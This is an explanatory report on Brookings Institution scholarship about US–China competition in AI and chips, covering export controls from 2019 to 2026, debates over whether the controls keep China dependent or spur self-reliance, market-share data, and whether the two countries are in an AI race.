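# Brookings on US–China competition in AI and chips

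## The China Center, the Global China project and US chip controls

Since the late 2010s, US–China competition over advanced technology has been sharpest in artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on. The US government's main tool is export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that dates from 1916, have written about this rivalry since 2019, mostly through the John L. Thornton China Center and a project named Global China. They do not all agree. In its disclosure for congressional testimony, Brookings states that it takes no organizational positions, and it requires scholars who testify to tell Congress that their views are their own.

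### The center, the project and their people

Brookings set up the China Center in 2006 with money from John L. Thornton, then chair of the Brookings board, and chose senior fellow Jeffrey Bader to direct it. The center publishes research, hosts public events and runs Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, meant to prepare or inform official ones. Brookings also had a partner center in Beijing with Tsinghua University for fourteen years, until October 2020.

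Ryan Hass has directed the China Center since July 2023, when he succeeded Cheng Li. Hass is a former diplomat who handled China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the National Security Council staff. At his appointment, Brookings named him as co-leader of the Global China project with Patricia M. Kim, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy. *Ryan Hass Appointed Director of Brookings China Center* (2023), published by the Scowcroft Group, a business consultancy, identifies him as a senior adviser to the firm. Kyle Chan, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on China's high-speed railways, joined as a fellow in October 2025. In *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he and Hass discussed whether America should slow China down or speed itself up, and Chan said he had moved from the "run faster" camp to the "run even faster" one.

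Global China predates Hass's directorship and extends beyond the center. *About the China Center* lists it as one of the center's projects, but it started as a venture of Brookings' whole Foreign Policy program and drew authors from across Brookings and outside. Brookings (2019) introduced it on a podcast that September. Its leaders included Hass, Tarun Chhabra and Rush Doshi. The Ford Foundation supported the project, which was originally planned to last two years. It has continued beyond that, and Brookings now counts four phases: China's emergence as a global actor, policy proposals, the side effects of US policy, and, most recently, how the United States and China might handle international crises.

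In *Rethinking US-China Competition* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2019), a debate held a few months before the project's public launch, its founders disagreed about how far to separate the US and Chinese economies. Chhabra thought some separation was inevitable in sensitive fields such as telecommunications, because the two countries depended on each other far more than they trusted each other. He also argued that China was already separating deliberately. Hass worried more that bad Cold War analogies would lead to bad policy. Chhabra and Doshi both left for President Biden's National Security Council staff in 2021. Chhabra was its senior director for technology when the administration issued the large chip controls of October 2022, so at least one founder worked on the policy that later contributors to the project assessed.

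### Donors with a stake

Companies that gain or lose from chip policy give money to Brookings. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, lists Amazon as giving between $500,000 and $999,999 and Meta between $250,000 and $499,999. Both buy very large numbers of AI chips. Microsoft, the chip designer Qualcomm and SK Inc., whose group includes the memory maker SK Hynix, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, gave between $50,000 and $99,999, and Taiwan's representative office in Washington gave more than TSMC. Nvidia, the company with the most obvious interest in chip policy, is not on the list.

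Other years look similar. Brookings (2023) recorded at least $2 million from Microsoft and at least $500,000 from Google in the second half of 2022, when the US issued the October controls. Brookings (2026) listed Google's charitable arm and Amazon as each giving between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. These totals aren't broken down by center, so they show that interested companies pay Brookings but not that any of the money reached its China scholars.

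*The Washington Post* reported in 2018 that Brookings had accepted funding from 2012 to 2018 from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that the US government would soon restrict. Funabashi (2019) wrote that the think tank was under scrutiny for six-figure donations from the company. Brookings publicly answers questions about foreign funding in general terms. It says that its policies do not let outside parties compromise its research, that it takes no money from the Chinese government, and that foreign governments typically supply less than 5 percent of its funds. The statements about government money do not settle questions about Huawei's donations, because Huawei is a company.

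### The 2020 papers and the 2021 book

Global China's dozen technology papers came out in April 2020 in partnership with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then a new center at Georgetown University. CSET brought unusual resources, including a large pipeline of translations from Chinese and data on patents, investment and scientific publications. When Brookings presented the papers at its *Global China* (2020) event that May, CSET's director, Jason Matheny, credited Chhabra with leading the center's part in the work.

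According to Brookings' *Global China* overview, the twelve papers covered 5G networks, digital payments, biotechnology, space, surveillance systems, power grid security, competition for skilled people, and the ways technology leaks between countries. Elsa Kania wrote on AI-enabled weapons. Only one paper, by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, was mainly about chips, and they argued for controls on the machines that make them.

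The recommendations differ. Michael Brown, Eric Chewning and Pavneet Singh wanted the United States to compete with China rather than contain it, chiefly by spending more on research and engineering talent. Remco Zwetsloot warned that restrictions can backfire, because China struggles to win back the scientists it loses abroad and benefits when the United States shuts them out. Tom Wheeler objected to large American technology firms citing the China threat as a reason not to regulate them. Several such firms are Brookings donors. Sheena Chestnut Greitens examined Huawei's "Safe City" surveillance systems, which the company claimed to have in 700 cities, and urged Washington to propose standards that would protect privacy and civil liberties. Papers like these are evidence against the idea that donors dictate conclusions, but only weak evidence, since Huawei's funding had stopped by then.

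The wider project produced more than 70 papers and primers, according to its publications editor, Reinert, in *Global China*. In 2021 the Brookings Institution Press published a collection from it, *Global China: Assessing China's Growing Role in the World*, edited by Chhabra, Doshi, Hass and Emilie Kimball. One of the book's seven parts covers technology competition. In *Global China's Growing Role in the World* (2021), a Brookings podcast episode about the book, Kimball put technology and innovation at the center of the rivalry. Hass said the chapters together left open whether China's strategy would work.

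### Dollar's problem

In December 2021 Hass, Kim and Kimball asked ten Brookings colleagues for written answers about technology competition with China (Hass, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The respondents agreed that more of the same would not be enough. They also broadly agreed that America's advantage lies in working with other countries, and that China has a clearer idea than the United States of what it wants technology for. Singh noted that American defense research once made up 36 percent of the world's research spending but only 3.1 percent by 2021. This makes any government policy harder, because the Pentagon can no longer steer innovation as it did. Chris Meserole singled out Taiwan, which makes so many chips that its capture or destruction would damage the whole digital economy.

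David Dollar, an economist at the China Center, made the argument that matters most for chip controls. He said that open trade and investment produce more innovation because they give firms bigger markets and more competitors, and because leading firms in many countries each specialize in a niche. Joshua Meltzer explained that restricting trade and investment shrinks the market, which reduces sales and therefore research. Dollar accepted that openness may also help China build weapons, and that separation in sensitive fields serves American security. But he thought it would be very hard in practice to close off only those fields, and he expected officials to err on the side of caution and block useful work along with dangerous work.

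It is a prediction about how governments behave, and Dollar gave no examples to support it and no test for deciding what to restrict. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, came closest to offering such a test. He wrote that advanced chips are strategically important but not every chip is, and that each restriction should address a concrete risk. This standard seems sensible, but applying it still requires a definition of which chips are advanced.

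### Making an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, so the chip has thousands of small circuits that multiply at the same time. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them in fabs, or chip factories. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan usually make Nvidia's most advanced chips.

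The fab starts with a thin disc of silicon and coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the exposed lines, lay down new material and polish the surface flat. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers over several months. Workers then cut the disc into separate chips and mount each AI chip beside stacks of very fast memory, because slower memory would leave the processor idle.

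Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a node and labeled in nanometers (nm), though the label no longer measures any part of the chip. A smaller number means a more advanced chip. A newer node fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area and uses less energy for each operation. This matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A country limited to older nodes can still build up a lot of compute (processing power for training and running AI), but it needs more chips and electricity for the same amount.

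Lithography largely determines which nodes a fab can reach. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older and less precise kind, use light with a wavelength as short as 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. A fab can print finer features than DUV normally allows by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass costs money and adds a chance of misalignment, which ruins chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Most other chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and this concentration makes the controls effective.

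### The controls, 2019 to 2026

The first Trump administration targeted Huawei and the sale of an ASML EUV machine to China. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before selling the company American goods or technology. The list restricts what Huawei can buy, although the moderator of the Chhabra and colleagues interview described it as effectively banning Huawei's products in the United States. In 2020 Commerce extended the rule to chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Meanwhile American officials pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship the EUV machine, and the Dutch withheld the license.

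On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration moved from restricting a company to restricting a country. It limited sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, of equipment for advanced fabs, and of American expertise to run those fabs. The Commerce Department measured a chip's power by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The restrictions applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed, reduced its data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

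Commerce closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test and adding one for performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370. Because the rules were precise, Nvidia could tell exactly what to build to stay outside them. Dollar had worried less about this problem than about the controls covering too much.

His own fear applies better to the next measure, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. It sorted countries into groups: eighteen allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The second Trump administration announced its repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying the rule would stifle American innovation and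 insult dozens of friendly governments.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The H200 scores about 15,800 under the 2022 formula, more than three times the old limit and between six and seven times the H20's score.

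Commerce wrote the terms into a rule in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, as it had before. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers, send the chips to an independent laboratory in the United States for testing, and keep shipments to China below half the volume sold at home. Buyers in China had to have procedures to prevent military use. The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

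That same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block such sales much as it can block arms deals. Smuggling also complicates the controls. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department unveiled a case against a network it accused of moving, or trying to move, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China and other barred destinations.

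## Whether export controls keep China dependent or make it self-reliant

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), the only paper mainly about chips in the 2020 Global China series, recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips but keep selling it the chips. China would then keep depending on foreign suppliers, whose governments could refuse sales to its military and surveillance agencies. This recommendation was narrower than the policy the United States later adopted.

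### Withholding machines and selling chips

Khan and Flynn started by pointing out that armed forces need advanced chips for drones and for the supercomputers that help design hypersonic and nuclear weapons, and that governments use them for mass surveillance. Older chips are a poor substitute because they cost too much to run.

Very few companies can make the best chips. In 2019, 94 companies ran or planned fabs for chips at 180 nm or below, but only Intel, Samsung and TSMC did so at 5 nm, and a leading fab cost more than $10 billion. The market has room for so few leading fabs that a heavily subsidized Chinese one would push out a fab somewhere else.

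The machines come from even fewer places. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 percent of the equipment market, and China had about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn thought China could not close that gap soon, even with large subsidies. A fab needs dozens of kinds of machine, and Chinese companies made only some of them, none good enough for a leading fab. They also lacked experienced engineers. When Washington restricted the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, American and Dutch suppliers pulled their staff out of its new $6 billion fab, and the company halted operations.

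Finally, they expected the lost production to move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, because world demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are. Equipment makers would sell to fabs there instead and lose little in the long run.

They quantify this by excluding every Chinese-owned fab able to make chips at 45 nm or below. China's share of world capacity, measured in silicon wafers processed each month, then falls from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, a loss of about 30 percent. They also count transistors to adjust for quality, and by that measure the share falls from 3 to 0.2 percent, a loss of 93 percent. The second fall is steeper because advanced nodes fit far more transistors on each wafer, so the excluded fabs accounted for nearly all of China's transistor output.

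The estimate describes an end state but gives no date for it. It assumes that machines already in China eventually wear out and that Chinese firms can't maintain them. It also counts planned production and treats every fab as running entirely at its most advanced node, which probably overstates how much China had to lose. It leaves out foreign companies' fabs in China. If the controls spared those, the quality-adjusted share of all fabs in China would fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

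Khan and Flynn's plan depended on continuing to sell chips to China because they worried about import substitution. If Chinese companies can't buy foreign chips, they will buy from Chinese fabs, and their money will help those fabs improve. So Khan and Flynn thought controls on chips might be unwise until controls on equipment had shrunk China's capacity. In the 2020 Brookings podcast *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions*, Khan added that some American chip companies earned between a quarter and two-thirds of their revenue in China and needed it to fund research. Dollar later made a similar argument about trade in general.

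The podcast's host, Lindsey Ford, asked how anyone would tell civilian buyers from military ones. Khan conceded that there was no precise solution, and suggested cutting off any private company caught working with the Chinese military. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a chip can help the military without ever leaving a civilian lab. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, reports that DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents.

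### The October 2022 rules

The Biden administration restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, explain that the equipment limits covered machines for making processors at about 16 nm or below, and that the rules also cut off Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment from American parts.

Chhabra moved from the 2020 project to the White House, but that doesn't establish that Khan and Flynn's paper shaped the rules, which differ greatly from its proposals. The administration restricted chips as well as chipmaking machines, and it set the threshold for machines at about 16 nm, where Khan and Flynn wanted 45 nm. It also acted alone at first. Rasser and Wolf warned that Japanese and Dutch companies could offer substitutes for the American machines within months. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted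 similar controls, but nobody has tried the policy behind the 0.2 percent estimate.

The two kinds of control also work against each other. Restricting foreign machines makes it hard for Huawei's suppliers to produce enough good chips, but restricting Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for. A policy that includes both may hold back Chinese chipmaking while helping to fund it, an outcome Khan and Flynn had hoped to avoid.

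### Hass, Sisson and Chan

Hass also values China's dependence, but he thinks the controls reduced it. In Brookings' 2025 collection of short essays, *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he wrote that the Biden administration wrongly assumed it could set the pace of China's progress. In his view, the controls had, if anything, the opposite effect, because Chinese firms came to rely less on American products and the country began a national campaign for self-reliance. He also thinks the controls took away a way to deter an attack on Taiwan, since the United States can't threaten to cut off products it already withholds.

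The argument about Taiwan depends on how long China would have stayed dependent. Rasser and Wolf considered a related argument for waiting, which was that AI's growing need for compute would give Washington more leverage later. They rejected it because nobody could forecast the best moment to act, and because more efficient methods might reduce the need for chips. Washington also still has some leverage, because Chinese fabs continue to buy foreign machines, parts and servicing.

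An obvious objection to Hass is that Xi Jinping was demanding self-reliance before the chip controls. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, makes this point. Hass agrees, but replies that China's campaign has become larger and faster than it was on course to be before October 2022. That is the right comparison, but he gives no figures for either side of it. He does cite a performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI models that shrank from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, but those figures don't measure progress in chips.

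Melanie Sisson, another Brookings scholar, drew a similar lesson in the same collection from DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 under the American restrictions, so she took it as a warning that restrictions can achieve only so much. She expected further controls to add little, because China had already adjusted.

R1 is good evidence that a lab with limited chips can build a strong model, but DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's chips, so it is weak evidence of self-reliance. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, points out in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that DeepSeek's founder had said the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access to the model, presumably because the company had too few chips to serve everyone.

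In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his April testimony to a House committee, Chan said export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making compute scarce, but might speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. China had ambitious plans for chips as early as 2014. Chan says two shocks accelerated them: the first Trump administration's moves against Huawei and the EUV sale, and then the rules of October 2022 and 2023. China then tried to build nearly the whole supply chain at home, which Chan said he didn't think any country had ever done, in Brookings' June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026).

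He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's. But he thinks Chinese chips could become good enough, especially for running already-trained models. Huawei also links hundreds of weaker chips into one system, which makes up for some of the gap but uses more power. He advises keeping the controls and putting most of the effort into American AI, including electricity supply and open-weight models.

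### Chip production and market share

Chan reported that Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of that. Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. His figures came from the research firm IDC, whose newer data show Nvidia's share falling further. This table compares 2025 figures from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* with early 2026 figures from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The Chinese companies' 2025 shares are calculated from units shipped, out of a total of about 4 million.

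| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44 percent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, so its increase was only about half the size of Nvidia's decline.

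Production plans are a less reliable guide than shipments. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and cited a plan by Cambricon to deliver 500,000 chips. Cambricon's 5 percent share is roughly 100,000 chips in six months, far behind the pace its plan requires.

The main limit is manufacturing, because Chinese fabs without EUV machines rely on repeated DUV exposures, which ruin many advanced chips. Citing Nikkei, Chan says SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and other fabs aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years.

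The fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market doesn't prove that the controls backfired. Its share fell partly because Washington forbade it to sell its best products there, and such a ban can reduce a company's share even if its rivals haven't improved at all. Beijing also reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), a news report from June, describes how the Chinese government was already steering buyers toward domestic chips by the time Trump allowed H200 sales. Bresnick says it has told data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

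Unit counts also give a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. Li (2026) makes this distinction in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, so even Nvidia's 34 percent share is hard to convert into compute.

Chips sold under a Chinese brand were not necessarily made in a Chinese fab. Miller cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped. Lutnick may have been wrong. Miller also reports that, until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei, and some of the Huawei chips that IDC counted in 2025 may well have come from that stock.

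### China without the controls

Judging the controls means comparing China's chip industry with the one it would have had without them. Miller thinks that in that case SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With more government money as well, it would likely have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. He thinks China in 2025 was a marginal producer by comparison, and that the controls on equipment worked. But he says the controls have not seriously slowed improvement in the quality of Chinese models.

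Miller thinks access to EUV would have led Beijing to spend more on chips, while Hass and Chan think being cut off did. In the June podcast, R. David Edelman, a nonresident fellow at the China Center, said "we may never know" whether Xi could have found enough support at home for such costly investment if the United States had not imposed its restrictions.

The best evidence on this question is in Khan and Flynn's paper. Of the first $12.7 billion that one Chinese state chip fund spent, up to 2017, 65 percent went to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. Chinese fabs could buy foreign machines at the time, so China had little urgent need to make its own. Now, according to Bresnick, the authorities have told fabs to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers. This fits Chan's account of a program that expanded to cover the whole supply chain after the controls. It doesn't prove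 that the controls caused the change, since a country might build fabs first and turn to machines later anyway, but it is better evidence than Nvidia's sales.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, rejects the idea that controls cause self-reliance. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that China came to dominate or supply itself in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls. These examples are good evidence against the view that continued sales would have kept China dependent forever, but they don't refute Hass, who claims only that the controls sped up China's move to self-reliance.

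Feith is more convincing on the size of the gap. He cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. He also rejects market share in China as a measure of success, because selling more chips there could help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones elsewhere. But if the gap is this wide, smuggling matters a great deal. Feith cites a middle estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. So part of China's progress under the controls came from American chips that the controls should have stopped.

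Rasser and Wolf accepted in 2022 that the rules would strengthen China's desire for self-reliance. They doubted that China could achieve it, because it had missed earlier targets and money alone could not supply the missing skills and parts. Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, thinks the desire can hardly grow any further. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off chips again at any time, so it will keep subsidizing its own industry even if the current rules are loose. Strict controls would therefore add little to the drive for self-reliance now, but would still make it harder for China to train models. He calls them a delaying tactic. Chan sees the facts similarly but concludes that the United States should concentrate on other things, while Bresnick wants it to tighten the controls. Bresnick's argument is about 2026, so it can be true even if Hass is right that the 2022 controls did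 a lot to create China's present campaign for self-reliance.

### The 2020 forecasts and China's fabs today

Khan and Flynn expected the ban on EUV machines to keep Chinese fabs from getting past 7 nm for the foreseeable future. Their prediction has held up well, although Chinese fabs have kept improving. In 2020 SMIC could make small numbers of 14 nm chips, about five years behind the leaders. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, five years after that node first reached mass production. A Huawei phone from late 2025 had a chip made with a denser SMIC process, but that process was still short of TSMC's 5 nm. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nm.

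The collapse to 0.2 percent has not happened. China's industry still supplies Huawei with AI chips, which it could not do if it had lost every fab at 45 nm and below. But the forecast assumed much stricter controls than the real ones, and Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch companies. The survival of China's fabs is therefore not evidence against Khan and Flynn's reasoning.

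Khan and Flynn's pessimism about Chinese equipment looks more doubtful. In the 2020 podcast, Khan said that China probably couldn't mass-produce chips at all using only its own machines, and that if it managed to within five years, the technology might be decades old. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine, the type that Khan and Flynn say can make chips from 45 nm down to 7 nm. A lab in Shenzhen has also built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Neither machine is used for mass production yet, and one working lithography machine is far from the complete domestic equipment industry that Khan and Flynn thought China couldn't build. Still, testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine in a fab is more progress than Khan's forecast suggested.

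The plan also depended on Chinese companies continuing to buy foreign chips. The Trump administration moved partway back toward Khan and Flynn's recommendations when it allowed H200 sales while keeping EUV machines out of China. But Feith says no H200s had reached China as of April 2026, and in June Bresnick wrote that Beijing had still not approved the imports. Feith suspects that some officials want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

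## Whether the United States and China are in an AI race

Export controls at best give the United States more time, so their value depends on what that time is for. American officials usually describe the contest with China as a race, which can mean three things. It can be a sprint to a finish line, normally artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can. It can be an endless struggle for a lasting lead, which brings economic and military benefits. Or it can be several contests at once, with each country ahead in some. A delay of a year or two could decide a sprint to AGI, but it would matter much less if China mainly wants cheap AI in its factories.

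### Earlier Brookings views

In 2019, Hass and Zach Balin objected to talk of an arms race in Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. They thought the United States and China were both pulling ahead of the rest of the world. They argued that if each country treated the other's every advance as its own loss, neither would have much reason to cooperate on shared problems. They made an exception for a few key technologies, which they wanted Washington to protect aggressively.

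Elsa Kania warned in a 2020 paper on Chinese AI weapons that China's armed forces might rush out unsafe or untested weapons in trying to get ahead.

The idea of a lasting lead is clearest in *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, a strategy brief from September 2022 (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022). It says that countries with a "sustainable advantage" in AI would gain economically and in national security. It proposes building that advantage through talent, technical standards, research and industrial policy, and supports export controls tailored to advanced military technology. The Biden administration issued much broader controls in October 2022.

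By 2025 Hass no longer expected a decisive lead. In Brookings' collection of short essays that year, he predicted that the two countries would run "side-by-side" for the foreseeable future. He reasoned that China produces four times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States each year, can put huge state resources into AI, and won't accept second place. He still expected leading labs in both countries to pursue the same goal, AGI, in parallel, but doubted that either side would reach it far ahead of the other. Kim, in the same collection, still called the competition a high-stakes race.

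### The model gap

Hass's main evidence was that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed from 9.3 to 1.7 percent. He gave no source, but the numbers match Stanford University's AI Index report for 2025, which took them from Chatbot Arena. On that website, people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

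Percentage leads in such ratings are misleading, because the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference in points is meaningful. Under the standard formula, a model *d* points ahead should win a vote with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The top ratings in February 2025 were roughly 1,400, so a 1.7 percent lead was about 23 points, and the American model would have won about 53 percent of the votes. In early 2024, when top ratings were nearer 1,250, its 9.3 percent lead would have won it about 65 percent. So the gap did narrow a lot, but people who vote on short answers can't easily tell which model would do better at a day's programming.

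More recent estimates give the gap in months. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind, with American models clearly ahead in math, coding and long tasks. R. David Edelman, in Brookings' June podcast, said the lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding benchmark, and Axios ran a headline saying China had erased America's lead. But Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* put K3 at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had replaced as the company's flagship in June. By that estimate, Hass was right that China would stay close, but it is still about one model generation behind.

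### China's civil and military aims

China does want to lead. Its 2017 national AI plan set goals of catching up by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming a global leader by 2030. But the plan doesn't define leadership as achieving AGI. In the June podcast, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that its officials take AI very seriously and want it in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, much as they once wanted the internet everywhere.

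Chinese policy documents mostly support him. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the government's AI Plus initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. This public evidence can't rule out a secret program, and some company founders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, do talk about AGI. Still, it would be odd for Beijing to leave the country's chips spread among competing companies if it were secretly racing to build AGI.

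The idea of a race fits military aims better, because armies care how they compare with their opponents. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defense and offense. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings defense scholar, expected that by 2030 AI would matter to militaries mainly for analyzing intelligence, managing battles and coordinating swarms of drones. His example was a hypothetical Chinese missile and drone barrage on Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam, at least ten times as large as the one Iran launched at Israel in 2024. He doubted human commanders could assign interceptors fast enough without AI.

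None of this requires AGI, but it creates its own danger. Edelman worries about an accident, such as a downed plane, in which an AI system played some part that neither government can explain. Officers would have less time to decide and to talk to the other side, and might trust the machine because they assume it is smarter than they are. Hass and Balin similarly warned in 2019 that each side's precautions could make the other feel less safe and speed up the process.

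### Chan's several races

Chan set out his alternative in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026 and repeated it to Congress in April. He argued that Chinese companies are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They do so partly because Beijing wants it and partly because they can't match American spending on compute. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025.

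Labs can make a model more efficient through quantization, which stores its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely so that it needs less memory and can run on fewer or weaker chips. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits. In March Chan wrote that Alibaba's methods could halve memory use without hurting performance. In April he added that some research had found performance losses at very low precision. Moonshot deals with this by training its model to work at 4 bits from the start. Other Chinese labs gain efficiency by activating only part of a model for each word, or by having it compare each word with only some of the earlier text.

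Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed its cases to Chinese labs including DeepSeek. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, because it has limits and the Chinese labs publish real innovations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. That model can be a competitor's, so this explanation doesn't exclude distillation.

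Adoption depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The developer gives the open model away, lets other companies build products on it, and sells them cloud services and support. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about Chinese models but would use them anyway, because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones and the work didn't need anything better.

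For physical products, Chan describes a loop in which factories install robots, the robots collect data as they work, and the manufacturer uses the data to build better robots, which more factories then buy. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry to install robots in and the strongest supply chain for their parts. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

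### Who leads in each contest

American companies lead by months on frontier models, and Chinese companies lead on price. Neither point is much disputed. But Edelman's 5 percent figure covers only what customers pay, so we can't infer from it what the models cost to run or whether the Chinese labs make money.

Download counts show that China leads in open-weight models, but not that it leads in adoption overall. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers now build more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. These counts leave out America's best models, which are the products most American labs sell, because their developers don't release the weights. Chan also says American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do.

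The evidence on robots is also mixed. China can build them in larger numbers and more cheaply, but Chan counts Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars and says American firms make some of the best AI models for controlling robots. Unitree's figure of 5,000 is for robots built, which is weaker evidence than the number doing useful work. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* goes further than Chan, saying China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in use in its ports, power grids and hospitals.

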